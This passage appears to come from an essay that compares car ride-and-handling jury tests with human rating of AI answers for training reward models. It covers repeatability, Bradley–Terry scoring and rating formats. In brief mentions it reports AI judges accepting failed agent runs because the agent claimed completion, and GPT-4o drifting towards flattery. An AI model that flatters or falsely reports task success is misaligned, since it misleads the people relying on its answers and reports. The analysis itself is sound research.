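Researchers can keep a driver in a study and still trust some of that driver's answers less than others. Driver F rated the response to a steering impulse in only four of the 16 configurations and left four other questions blank throughout. Ash kept the ratings but advised caution about any correlation involving F's steering impulse ratings.

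### Asking the same person twice

The direct way to find inconsistent raters is to have them rate the same thing twice. Gil Gómez and colleagues used a blind test to check how repeatable drivers' ratings of steering and handling were. Hiding the repeat matters because a driver who recognises the car can give the earlier score from memory.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did the same with AI answers. It examined whether people want a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Its 87 participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific, compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The chatbot had access to its memories about the participant when writing one answer but not the other.

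Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. They repeated their preference in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called one answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

Participants could also say that the answers were about the same, so some of the 24 changes may have been moves to a tie instead of reversals. Because the sample was small, a rough calculation puts the true rate between 57% and 79%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The researchers still tested their reward model only on the strong preferences. It predicted 72.8% of them correctly, but that result is little evidence of how well it would predict closer comparisons. Inconsistent answers also limit how accurate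 any model can appear, which is known as the noise ceiling.

A repeat rate of 68% sounds poor, but it is compatible with fairly firm preferences. Suppose each person really prefers one answer in every pair and reports that preference with probability p. Leaving ties aside, two judgments match when both are right or both are wrong:

chance of a match = p² + (1 − p)²

If p is 0.8, this comes to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. People who report their real preference four times out of five would agree with themselves only 68% of the time, and two people with identical preferences would agree with each other just as often. So a developer needs to know how often each rater would give the same answer twice before concluding that two raters have different tastes.

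### Selecting reliable raters

Some ride and handling researchers test raters first and use only the good ones. In one of the earliest handling studies, Bergman chose people for their ability to rate. Bergman still reported that standard deviations of two points were common even among highly trained drivers, on a ten-point scale where most ratings fell between 6 and 9. In *Correlation between objective and subjective tests for vehicle ride comfort evaluations*, Boke, Bozkurt and colleagues (2022) identified reliable drivers and then ran their ride tests with them.

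Selecting raters this way requires many repeated judgments. Suppose 20 raters all repeat their judgments 68% of the time, and each judges five items twice. Each rater has a 0.68⁵, or about 15%, chance of matching on all five. About three of the 20 would therefore appear perfectly reliable by luck, and choosing them would gain nothing. The ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* averaged only seven or eight repeats each, which is enough to roughly estimate the group's reliability but not to rank its members.

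A rater can give the same judgment every time and still be wrong. For example, someone who always picks the longer answer will pass any repeat test. To catch this, developers need some items with known answers, or pairs of answers that differ only in length.

Selecting raters because they agree with one another is riskier, since it removes careful people with unusual tastes as well as careless people. Selecting judgments by agreement carries the same risk. Wang and colleagues kept only the judgments that agreed best, which probably removed many mistakes, but the remaining agreement overstates how far the original raters agreed.

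*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* instead removed 151 of its 972 first-time judgments because the answers were incomplete or the participant had failed an attention check or otherwise behaved abnormally. Attention checks are a safer filter than agreement because they don't depend on which answer the person prefers.

### Who judges AI answers

Recent AI studies choose raters to suit the question, much as Coyne's distinction between evidence about facts and evidence about preferences would suggest. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people judged answers based on their own memories, because nobody else could say whether the personal touches were welcome. When the model had ordinary instructions to use memories where appropriate, people preferred the answer with memory 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9%.

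AI evaluators were poor substitutes for these users. A language model acting as judge predicted 59.6% of the users' strong preferences, and existing reward models averaged 58.8%, although both could read the memories. They also chose the answer with memory substantially more often than users did. This resembles Matsushita's objection to trained drivers, who are also skilled assessors with different tastes.

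Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, asked the more factual question of whether AI agents operating a computer had finished their tasks. Their annotators were six computer science graduate students, who first used the software themselves to learn what it could do. For image editing, where errors can be hard to see, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EditScore*, used only experts in generative AI.

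None of these three studies gave the same items to both experts and ordinary users. They show whom researchers trust with each kind of question, but not how much expertise improves the answers. Vaculín and colleagues' design allows that direct comparison for cars, but such comparisons still seem to be rare for AI.

The evidence on shared bias is stronger. Sun and colleagues tested 27 AI models as judges and found that they shared a bias towards leniency. The models often accepted a failed run because the agent had declared the task complete, and they did this far more often than they rejected a successful run. A vote among such judges would tend to preserve the bias. Human users can share a bias too. In 2025, their approval helped push OpenAI's GPT-4o towards flattery.

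Luo and colleagues averaged repeated scores from a single AI judge. Their smallest reward model scores each edited image by writing out its reasoning, which varies from one attempt to the next. It agreed with the human experts' overall preferences 65.9% of the time with one score per image, 71.4% with the average of two, and 72.7% with the average of four. The smaller second gain suggests that the model repeats most of its remaining mistakes on every attempt. But part of the first gain may have come from breaking ties, because the test counts a tie as an error.

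### Talking it over

After a ride test, drivers discuss their scores with the engineers. Luo and colleagues made discussion part of the rating itself. Two experts looked at five edited versions of an image together, talked about any flaws, and agreed on a ranking. The researchers compared four such pairs with four experts working alone on the same images.

| What the experts ranked | Strict agreement, working alone | Strict agreement, in pairs |
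|---|---|---|
| Whether the edit followed the instruction | 90.3% | 93.3% |
| Whether the rest of the image stayed the same | 82.9% | 95.0% |
| Overall quality | 79.1% | 90.3% |

The biggest improvement was in spotting unwanted changes to the image. Luo and colleagues suggest that one person easily overlooks a small background distortion that a partner can point out. Agreement was lowest on overall quality in both conditions, which they attribute to its being more subjective. This somewhat supports the ride engineers' practice of rating attributes separately.

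Discussion may not have caused all of the improvement, because averaging two people's independent rankings might also have raised agreement. Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy. Each pair's rankings matched the majority of all the pairs more than 94% of the time on every measure, but that majority included the pair's own ranking.

Discussion is most useful when the question has a definite answer. If two people disagree about which of two poems is more moving, discussing it may only show who gives way first. It also leaves no record of how much they originally disagreed, unless they write down their separate answers beforehand.

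Sun and colleagues kept independent rating separate from discussion. Three annotators independently watched each of 1,128 recordings of an AI agent at work, decided whether it had succeeded, and wrote down their reasons. All three agreed on 75% of the recordings. Two senior reviewers examined the other 282 together and decided each one by discussion rather than by counting votes.

Pairs of annotators agreed on 83.3% of the recordings on average. Sun and colleagues also report a "calibrated" score of 0.797 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The standard version of alpha would be lower, because with two possible verdicts and 83.3% agreement it cannot be higher than about 0.67.

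The reviewers discarded 109 recordings with quality problems instead of forcing a verdict, much as the Leeds/MIRA drivers could answer "don't know". A later check of 373 recordings, chosen as candidates for a set of especially hard cases, still found 18 with the wrong verdict. The whole process took about 800 hours, roughly 43 minutes per recording. That is too long for most developers to spend on a large training set, but more realistic for the smaller sets they use to test reward models.

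The annotators' disagreements also helped to build the final hard set, which came mostly from recordings they had split on. On that set, the average AI judge was right only 52% of the time, and the best was right less than 70% of the time.

### When people want different things

Two annotators who disagree about whether an agent finished its task can't both be right, but two people who disagree about whether they like a firm seat or a joke may both be. Averaging helps with the first kind of disagreement. If three people each judge correctly 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), and more people would improve it further. With the second kind, there is no single right answer for the average to approach.

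Mistakes by raters and real differences in their preferences can produce the same data. Suppose 60% of all judgments favour a short answer, A, over a detailed one, B. This could happen because everyone prefers A but chooses B by mistake 40% of the time, or because 60% of people prefer A, 40% prefer B, and nobody makes mistakes.

| | Everyone prefers A, with 40% mistakes | 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B, with no mistakes |
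|---|---|---|
| Judgments favouring A | 60% | 60% |
| Two people agree | 52% | 52% |
| One person gives the same answer twice | 52% | 100% |
| Users who get the answer they like less if the chatbot always gives A | 0% | 40% |

The 52% is 0.6² + 0.4², the chance that two independent judgments both favour A or both favour B. You can tell the two cases apart from repeat judgments, but not from agreement between raters.

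A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these judgments would score A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in both cases. A policy trained on that score would tend towards A, even if 40% of users wanted B. Asking another thousand people would make the 60% estimate more precise, but the policy would still tend towards A.

Real data usually contains both mistakes and differences in taste. Suppose people repeat their own choices 68% of the time but agree with each other only 56% of the time. Two people whose real preferences match on a pair would agree on it 68% of the time, and two whose preferences differ would agree 32% of the time. An overall agreement rate of 56% then means their real preferences match on about two thirds of the pairs: (0.56 − 0.32) / (0.68 − 0.32) = 0.67. This calculation assumes that every pair is equally difficult and that nobody's taste changes between sessions, so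 the result is only a rough guide.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected enough ratings to see how widely people differ. They used 50 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a metaphor about time. For each request, 25 people rated each of 15 answers and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of answers, for a total of 31,250 judgments. On some pairs, the judgments were spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other.

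Jiang and colleagues interpret much of this spread as personal preference. That is plausible for metaphors, but with a single rating from each of 25 people, they can't distinguish differences in taste from inconsistent rating. To do so, they would need some of the same people to rate the same answers again.

They also compared the average human rating with scores from six leading reward models. The match was noticeably worse for answers that divided the raters and for answers that people on average considered about equally good. Some of this drop is probably statistical, because the average rating is less precise when raters disagree more, and small random errors can change the order of answers that are nearly equal in quality. Both effects would weaken the correlation even for a very good reward model.

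Jiang and colleagues still find the average useful. They argue that a reward model should score two different answers equally if they have the same average rating. In practice, reward models often score one well above the other, and training then favours that one for no good reason. This might contribute to the sameness they found in AI writing. When 25 language models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors compared time to a river or a weaver. Jiang and colleagues did not establish the cause, and similar training data could also explain it.

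Raters can differ for reasons other than taste. Ride researchers often record each rater's height, weight and age, because a person's body affects how a vibration feels. Guastadisegni and colleagues say these records can help explain unusual scores. But in a small jury, almost any outlier will be the tallest, lightest or oldest person, so engineers should decide which differences they expect to matter before they see the ratings. For people who rate AI output, the equivalent would be to record how much they know about the subject, since an explanation that helps a beginner may bore a specialist.

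Car makers can handle differences in taste in a way that chatbot developers mostly can't. Suppose buyers of sports cars rate a firm suspension 9 and a soft one 3, while buyers of family cars do the reverse. With equal numbers of each, both suspensions average 6 and look mediocre, even though each would delight half the market. A car maker can avoid this problem by choosing a target customer and picking a jury to match, or by fitting a suspension that drivers can switch between firm and soft.

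A general-purpose chatbot has no single target customer. Its developers can let users choose a style, or they can train a reward model that takes the user into account, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does by including the user's memories. Both options require recording each person's ratings separately, because nobody can recover the two groups from an average of 6.

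## Choosing between ratings and comparisons

A jury's answers depend on how its members are asked to give them. A driver can score a car out of ten, say which of two cars rides better, or rank several cars. Car makers and sound engineers have tried all three methods, and most new scales were attempts to fix a fault in an older one. The history of the scales comes mainly from research on handling, and the best experiments on comparisons come from research on vehicle sound.

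### Ten points, four of them in use

The most common scales in ride research come from two SAE International standards. J1060, which dates from 1973, covers disturbances from tyres, such as thumps, slaps and shakes. Its current version is SAE International's *Subjective Rating Scale for Evaluation of Noise and Ride Comfort Characteristics* (2014). J1441, which first appeared in 1985, covers ride and handling more widely.

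Both scales that Guastadisegni and colleagues describe run from 1 to 10. Each whole number has an adjective, and drivers may give decimals. A rating of 5 means borderline, above 5 means acceptable, and below 5 means unacceptable.

That dividing line helps an engineer decide whether to approve a car. It helps less in comparing good cars, because hardly any car on sale rates as low as borderline. Ash therefore puts the scale's effective length, the number of points raters actually use, at about four (6 to 9).

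The two-point standard deviation that Bergman reported for trained drivers is large for such a short scale. Suppose two separate juries with that much scatter each rate a different car. For a half-point difference between the cars to be twice its standard error, each jury would need 128 drivers, since 2 × √(2/128) = 0.25. Having the same drivers rate both cars would cancel out differences in how harshly they rate and reduce the number of drivers needed.

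Scores that all lie between 6 and 9 cannot have a standard deviation of two unless the jury has only two members. Where the standard deviation was that large, some of Bergman's drivers must have given scores outside this usual range.

Later researchers changed the wording and layout of the SAE scale that Ash reviews, which had a "very poor" but no "very good". Matsushita replaced "very poor" with "bad", but a ten-point scale still has no middle point, and drivers still distinguished poorly around "fair". Sano removed the adjectives and told drivers to treat the scale as continuous, but because they had to write down a number, they still used whole and half points. The variance in Sano's ratings was mostly below one. Ash attributes this to the driving simulator, which gave every driver the same conditions, so some of the scatter in road tests may come from the road rather than the scale.

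SAE International warns in J1441 that the scale may not be suitable for correlating ratings with objective measurements, and it discusses alternatives in an appendix. The industry's default scale may therefore be a poor choice for predicting ratings from sensors.

### Breaking one judgment into steps

In *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities*, Cooper and Harper (1969) present a scale for test pilots with ten categories, each described in detail. The form includes the questions and instructions. Each description covers the aircraft's characteristics, how well it performs, and how hard the pilot must work to compensate for its faults during a defined task.

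The last item measures effort, which performance alone can hide. In *Subjective and objective assessment of manual, supported, and automated vehicle control*, researchers varied tyre pressure and lane width, and drivers kept their performance constant by changing how much effort they put into steering. Developers could ask a similar question about AI answers, such as how much editing a summary needs before someone can use it.

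In practice, detailed descriptions did not widen the usable range of the scale much. Käppler learned from people who had worked with Harper that pilots mostly use points 1 to 3, and Ash considers the scale hardly better than the SAE one at telling similar vehicles apart. Ash attributes the scale's success partly to highly trained pilots and tightly defined manoeuvres, which car tests often lack. Käppler thought this explained why early attempts to adapt the scale to cars had failed. *The development of a multidimensional scale to evaluate motor vehicle dynamic qualities* (2005) later reported a valid and reliable car scale based on an aircraft method. The car scale takes the type of car into account, since behaviour that suits a sports car may not suit an executive saloon.

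On Käppler's scale, the driver first chooses a broad section and then marks a point within it. The driver never weighs more than four options at a time, and if each step offered four, the scale could separate 16 levels. Käppler also spaced the descriptions evenly and used an odd number of them, which leaves a neutral point for a car that behaves as expected. Evaluations using the scale reportedly showed a marked improvement in effective length and reliability, though Ash finds it less versatile than the other scales.

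Chen solved the same problem more simply with the Leeds/MIRA project's seven-point scale, which ran from worse to better than a reference car. Raters could use all seven points for acceptable cars, because even a good car could be better or worse than the reference.

The drawback is that a score's meaning depends on the reference. A 6 against a poor reference car may describe a worse ride than a 3 against an excellent one, and neither number shows whether the car is good enough to sell. Even ratings on the SAE scale are partly relative in practice, since drivers usually start with a baseline setting to keep their scores consistent.

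### Comparing two at a time

In a paired comparison, the rater sees, hears or drives two items and says which is better. Ash notes that this is easier than giving a number and can reveal very small differences.

In *Evaluation of Annoyance Response to Engine Sounds Using Different Rating Methods*, Khan, Johansson and Sundback (1996) had 60 listeners, half of them trained, rate 16 recordings of diesel and ethanol engines for annoyance on an eleven-point scale and also compare recordings in pairs. Trained and untrained listeners both gave consistent comparisons, but only the trained ones gave consistent ratings. The listeners' ratings agreed better on the extreme sounds than on the moderate ones.

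The researchers then tried to predict annoyance from measured properties of the sounds. Their formulas explained 94% of the variation in scores from the comparisons and 80% in scores from the ratings. Part of that gap may come from the formulas, since the one for comparisons had two components and the one for ratings had one. The comparisons also recorded more than a choice, because listeners marked on a 10 cm line how much more annoying one sound was than the other.

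Paired comparison gets expensive quickly. The number of possible pairs of n items is:

pairs = n(n − 1) / 2

Comparing every pair of Chen's 16 configurations takes 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 comparisons, or 240 drives if the driver tries both cars each time. At five minutes a drive, one driver would need 20 hours. Rating each configuration once against a reference takes 16 comparisons.

Engineers at MIRA reduced the work by having drivers rank three vehicles per session. Seven well-chosen sets of three cover all 21 pairs of seven cars exactly once, which takes 21 drives instead of 42. But Ash reports that the method suits only 3, 4 or 7 items, or multiples of 7, so it would not suit 16 configurations.

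Khan and colleagues divided their 16 sounds into three groups of six, with one sound common to all three groups. Each group needed 15 pairs, for a total of 45 instead of the 120 needed to compare every sound with every other. The common sound links the groups, but any error in its position shifts a whole group relative to the others.

### Checking for circular choices

Comparisons, unlike single ratings, allow a check for circular choices. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, so choosing C over A is circular. HEAD acoustics' *Performing Jury Tests* (2022), a guide from a maker of sound-testing equipment, suggests that when this happens often, the task may be too demanding, the instructions unclear, or the sounds too similar. It also recommends repeating pairs in reverse order, since the order can affect the answer.

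Comparing three cars in pairs can come out in eight ways, two of which are circular, so a person who guesses will produce a circle a quarter of the time. Sixteen cars contain 560 sets of three, so a guesser would produce about 140 circles. Counting circles would therefore expose careless drivers whom Ash's search for matching answers could miss.

A check for circular preferences has to be applied to each person separately, because a group's majority preferences can be circular even when no member's are. Suppose one rater ranks three cars A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, so the circle comes entirely from differences in their tastes.

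### What a ranking loses

A rater can also rank all the items at once. This is quicker than comparing every pair, but it strains the rater's memory when there are many items. It also hides circular choices, because a ranking cannot contain them.

Ranking also loses the distances between items. Cars that deserve scores of 9, 8.9 and 4 get the same ranking as cars that deserve 9, 6.5 and 4. Averaging several people's ranks can produce uneven distances, but HEAD acoustics advises deciding case by case whether those distances mean anything. If everybody agrees on the order, the average ranks are evenly spaced no matter how much the cars differ.

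Rankings from separate sessions are not comparable either. The best of five poor cars may ride worse than the worst of five good ones. One remedy is to include the same reference item in every session. In *Drum Sound from Floor Coverings*, a thesis on the sound of footsteps, Johansson (2005) notes that a reference can turn relative judgments into an absolute ranking.

### Turning choices into scores

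The Bradley–Terry model recovers distances from how often raters choose each item. It gives every item a score, s, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Equal scores give 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. To find the gap from a win rate P, rearrange the formula:

sA − sB = ln(P / (1 − P))

If A beats B 75% of the time, the gap between them is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. Gaps add up, so the model can predict results for pairs that nobody has compared. If B also beats C 75% of the time, the gap between A and C is about 2.20, and A should beat C 90% of the time.

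The distances between items come from raters' inconsistency. If everyone always prefers A to B, the formula gives an infinite gap, whether B has a faint squeak or shakes violently. A gap therefore measures how consistently people prefer one item to the other, which isn't always the same as how much better they think it is.

*Deriving ratio-scale measures of sound quality from preference judgments* (2003) argues for asking listeners only simple preference questions and then deriving the scale with a model like this one. This approach has the advantage that researchers can test whether the model fits. The usual alternative, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, assumes a slightly different curve, but Johansson found that the choice between the two models is not crucial.

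Codda, Crenna and Rossi, in *Jury-Test Methods for the Measurement of Perceived Quantities*, report data somewhat at odds with the model. Thirty-two people compared six recordings of car doors closing, which gave about 33 judgments for each pair. The table shows how often the two most popular sounds, C and E, won.

| | Against A | Against B | Against D | Against F | Against each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
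| Sound C | 88% | 91% | 77% | 85% | 34% |
| Sound E | 93% | 75% | 73% | 76% | 66% |

E beat C in direct comparisons, but C did better than E against three of the other four sounds. When every pair has the same number of judgments, the Bradley–Terry model ranks items by total wins, and E and C have nearly equal totals. The fitted scores would predict that E beats C about 52% of the time, instead of the observed 66%. With so few judgments, the difference could be due to chance.

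Codda and colleagues suspect a real cause. The jury also placed the sounds on a scale, replaying any of them as often as they liked, and this time C came out slightly ahead of E. The researchers suggest that people hearing the whole set judged mainly by smoothness, where C was a little better, while people hearing only C and E noticed that E was more sharply defined. For sounds recorded inside a car, the two methods gave the same order.

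Raters of AI answers might likewise focus too much on whatever differs between the two answers they are comparing. A small follow-up in which some raters see five or six answers together would help show whether they do.

### The same formula in a reward model

A reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so developers replace the fixed score s with a function r(x, y). It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number. If people chose answer y⁺ over answer y⁻, the Bradley–Terry model gives that choice the probability:

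P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))))

Training looks for the function that makes the human choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of seeing all of them is the product of their individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is easier to work with. A minus sign makes lower values better, and dividing by the number of pairs, N, gives an average:

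loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln P

| Score of chosen answer minus score of rejected answer | Probability given to the human choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1.10 | 25% | 1.39 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1.10 | 75% | 0.29 |
| 2.20 | 90% | 0.11 |

Each training step raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, with a strength proportional to 1 − P, so a pair the model gets badly wrong has more influence than one it already gets right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies this as logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, applied to differences in score.

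*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the method needs no absolute scores from raters. As a result, the model's scores have no fixed zero. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change the gaps between those scores, so it would not change the loss. If an answer about cooking scores 3 and an answer about tax scores 2, the cooking answer isn't necessarily better. The same problem arises when comparing rankings from two sessions.

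A reward model trained this way doesn't have to compare every pair. It can score 16 answers one by one and then sort them. Some reward models instead read two answers together and pick the better one. *RewardAnything* (2025) says that this fits human judgment better but needs n(n − 1)/2 comparisons to rank n answers, so 16 answers would again take 120.

### What the model assumes about raters

The Bradley–Terry model treats all raters as if they shared one scale and were equally careful. In the example with three cars and three raters, the model would give all the cars the same score, though every rater had a clear favourite.

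Careless rating shrinks the gaps between scores. Suppose careful raters prefer A to B 90% of the time, a gap of 2.20. If they guessed on half of the pairs, A would win only 70% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5), and the gap would fall to 0.85 even though the answers differed just as much in quality. Scores from two groups of raters can therefore differ in spread simply because one group was more tired or had less time.

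The model also can't distinguish between a rater's reasons for choosing an answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a rater who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. If most raters do this, their choices will be consistent and the model will fit them well.

### Ties and strength of preference

A rater who notices no difference but has to choose can only guess. Johansson generally recommends allowing ties, because they add information and can make the scores more precise. Ties also let researchers measure how large a difference must be for people to notice it. In Johansson's tests, two footstep sounds had to differ in loudness by about 8% before half the listeners noticed.

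If raters can't choose a tie, a 50–50 result could mean that nobody can tell two answers apart, or that half the raters strongly prefer each one. Even when the data includes ties, training a reward model can erase this distinction. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes how Nakano and colleagues handled a tie by averaging the log-probabilities of the two possible choices. The loss for that pair is then lowest when the two scores are equal. But 100 ties produce the same loss as 50 choices for each answer, so the reward model is trained the same way in both cases.

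Many developers also ask raters how strong their preference is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes five-point and eight-point scales that run from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. These resemble Chen's scale, except that the reference is the other answer, so it changes from pair to pair. Some developers collect these strength ratings but train only on which answer was preferred.

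Other papers use the labels as a filter. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the "much better" choices, which made its data cleaner but left 291 of its 821 usable judgments, or 35%.

A gentler option is to give each label its own target probability, t:

loss for one pair = −t × ln P − (1 − t) × ln(1 − P)

Setting t to 1 gives the ordinary loss, and setting it to 0.5 gives the loss for a tie. Repeat judgments can suggest values in between. The repeat rates in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* imply, by the formula for matching answers, that people report their real preference about 85% of the time when they say "much better" and 71% when they say "slightly better". Those values correspond to score gaps of about 1.7 and 0.9, so a strong preference would count roughly twice as much as a slight one. The sample of repeats was small, so another developer would need to measure its own repeat rates.

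Raters use strength labels differently too, with some often choosing "much better" and others hardly ever doing so. Comparing how often each rater uses each label would show whether one rater's "slightly better" means the same as another's "much better".

### Ratings and comparisons for AI answers

In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) ran into the opposite of the SAE scale's problem. They wanted to train a model to ask good questions about scientific papers, as a peer reviewer would. In a pilot, annotators scored questions from 1 to 5 on effort (whether answering takes real thought), evidence (whether the question draws on specific content) and grounding (whether it is anchored in the paper). A quarter of the way through the pilot, more than 85% of the scores were 1 or 5.

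Drivers and these annotators both used far fewer points than their scales offered. Drivers use only the upper middle of a ten-point scale, and the annotators used only the ends of a five-point one. Sharma and colleagues switched to yes-or-no labels, which match how the annotators were already answering. Adding the three labels for each question still gives a total from 0 to 3.

The bunching doesn't prove that a five-point scale is wrong for AI answers in general. The annotators were the researchers themselves, who had probably formed firm ideas about what makes a good question. Most of the questions may also really have been very good or very bad. HEAD acoustics recommends plotting the ratings and, if there are two peaks, checking whether they come from two groups of raters. With AI data, the peaks could also come from two groups of answers, which would be worth checking too.

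Yes-or-no labels also have limits. In the later human evaluation, questions by the language model Qwen2.5-32B averaged 0.05 out of 3. With scores this close to zero, readers can't tell which of its questions are worse than others. Comparisons still work for such items because raters can prefer one bad question to another.

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues report in *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) that most published studies favour comparisons over ratings, with one exception that they know of. The legal experiment by Yang and colleagues also favoured comparisons, though it did not test the format alone. Ratings are quick to give, and many services already have a lot of them. But the best items may all get the top score, which makes it impossible to rank them.

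Fageot and colleagues combine the two formats by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item. A favourable rating means the real item was preferred to the imaginary one, and an unfavourable rating means the reverse. The model learns the imaginary item's score from the data. Like the borderline 5 on the SAE scale and Chen's reference car, the imaginary item provides a fixed point, which comparisons alone lack.

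In simulations with known true scores, splitting a fixed budget between ratings and comparisons could beat spending it all on either one. This happened when ranking the best items correctly mattered most and the method directed comparisons towards those items. Car makers could do the same by having drivers rate every prototype and then compare only the top three or four. The simulated raters followed rules that the researchers had written, so the result still needs a test with real people.

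Tiered rankings are another compromise. The rater sorts several answers into levels, and answers on the same level count as ties. If one of four answers is on the top level, two are in the middle and one is at the bottom, a single sorting task gives five wins and one tie. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* reports that OpenAI turned each ranking into all of its possible pairs for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. A developer could do the same with tiers.

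The pairs derived from a single ranking are not independent evidence. If a rater misreads the best of four answers and puts it last in a strict ranking, three of the six pairs are reversed. Raters can also put most answers in the same tier, just as ratings can bunch together. If a rater puts eight of ten answers in one tier, that tier alone produces 28 ties among the 45 pairs. Few studies seem to compare tiered rankings directly with ordinary pairwise comparisons, so the main argument for tiered rankings is that they save raters time.

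### Matching the format to the purpose

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends using reward models that score answers separately when each answer needs its own score, and ones that compare answers when relative quality matters more. The same distinction is a reasonable starting point for human raters.

| Purpose | Suitable format | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
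| Deciding whether a car is good enough to approve | SAE 1 to 10 scale | Most cars score between 6 and 9 |
| Correlating ratings with measurements | Rating against a reference car, as Chen did | Scores depend on the reference |
| Judging how hard a vehicle is to control | Cooper–Harper scale | Needs trained raters and defined tasks |
| Finding small differences between a few items | Paired comparison with ties | The number of pairs grows quickly |
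| Collecting opinions from untrained people | Paired comparison | Doesn't show whether any item is acceptable |
| Training a reward model on tone or style | Paired comparison with ties and strength labels | Scores have no fixed zero, and raters use the labels differently |
| Checking whether an answer meets a definite requirement | Yes or no | Cannot separate two answers that both fail |
| Finding the best of many items | Ratings for all, then comparisons among the leaders | Evidence comes from simulations |
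| Sorting several answers to one prompt quickly | Tiered ranking | One mistake affects several pairs |

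## Keeping the rating conditions from changing the answer

A driver can give the same car two different scores because of something other than its ride, such as the badge, a noisy engine or the car driven just before. Psychologists call these context effects. They do the most harm when they favour some cars over others. Few ride studies report the size of these effects, and much of the evidence therefore comes from research on vehicle sound and from vibration laboratories.

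### Brand and appearance

CNW Marketing Research showed people the same small car, a Chevrolet Cobalt, under different badges. According to the Cars.com article *What's in a Brand Name*, the car scored 6.9 out of 10 as a Chevrolet, 8.6 as a Toyota, 6.2 as a Ford and 6.1 as a Chrysler. The 2.5-point spread is large because most cars score between 6 and 9. But people were rating quality and reliability, which nobody can judge by looking at a car. People feel ride directly, so the badge may affect ride ratings less.

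Knowing which car they are rating can sway even experts. Van de Ponseele (2010), in *Recent Advances in Sound Quality*, describes ranking recordings of eight cars identified only by number and placing one fifth. After hearing the recordings again with the names attached, Van de Ponseele moved this "fabulous vehicle" to second, and realised only days later what had happened. People also score a car differently, knowingly or not, when they personally prefer it.

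Researchers can easily hide a car's brand when they play recordings, but hiding it is hard on the road, where the driver sees the bonnet and holds the steering wheel. *Brand effect* reports that Jaguar tried a statistical remedy, commissioning consultants to measure how much the brand influenced ratings at car clinics, events where consumers assess new models. Such an estimate is most convincing when people rate the same car with and without its badge. Otherwise analysts may mistake a real difference between two makers' cars for an effect of reputation.

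### Noise, view and road

Noise can raise or lower discomfort ratings, depending on the question. For *The discomfort produced by noise and whole-body vertical vibration* (2014), Huang and Griffin sat 24 people on a hard seat on a vibrating platform, with their eyes closed and headphones on. Each vibration lasted four seconds. In one session people rated only the discomfort from the vibration, and in another they rated their overall discomfort. The table shows the median ratings for the middle of the seven vibration strengths.

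| What people rated | No added noise | With the loudest noise (88 dBA) |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort from the vibration | 135 | 100 |
| Overall discomfort | 49 | 164 |

Huang and Griffin rescaled each person's ratings separately for each session, so the numbers can be compared across a row but not down a column. The fall in the first row was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests. Overall discomfort rose clearly with noise at every vibration strength.

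They found that a simple formula predicted overall discomfort well:

overall discomfort = √(noise discomfort² + vibration discomfort²)

The formula implies that a noisy car can hide an improvement in its ride. In the session on overall discomfort, the loudest noise alone scored 135 and this vibration alone scored 49, which gives a predicted total of 144. Halving the discomfort from the vibration would lower the total by only about 5%, to 137. In a silent car, the same improvement would halve the total. An engineer who asks only about overall comfort could therefore reject a better suspension because the test car had a loud engine.

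The balance between sound and vibration also depends on driving conditions. In *Sound and vibration influence overall ride comfort in a combustion passenger car* (2023), ten people rode through eight driving scenarios, and different noises dominated at low and high speeds. A mismatch between what they heard and what they felt added to their discomfort.

What people see also affects how they rate a ride. In laboratory tests reported in *Effects of Driver's Head Motion and Visual Information on Perception* (Kato, Kitazaki and Sonoda, 2009), people perceived the same motion differently, and rated the flatness of the ride differently, when the view changed, for example when the bonnet was in a different place. Two cars with identical suspensions but different bonnets might therefore get different scores.

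Engineers have to account for weather, road surface and traffic. Reichart and Meschke (2008), in *Methodologies and Tools for Objectifying Subjective Aspects of Long Distance Driving*, tested one Volkswagen research car on motorways and country roads, with comfortable and sporty settings. Drivers noticed the difference between settings, but traffic also seemed to affect their ratings. Its influence was hard to isolate because drivers' impressions of the traffic varied. The researchers suggest using recorded data to measure traffic instead, such as the distance to the vehicle in front.

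### The cars that came before

People judge a vibration partly by comparing it with others, so a car that feels smooth after a rough one may feel ordinary after a limousine. Suzuki (1997), in *Effects of frame of reference on the judgments of whole-body vibration intensity*, tested 80 people on a rig that imitated a moving train and found that such comparisons had a clear effect on their judgments.

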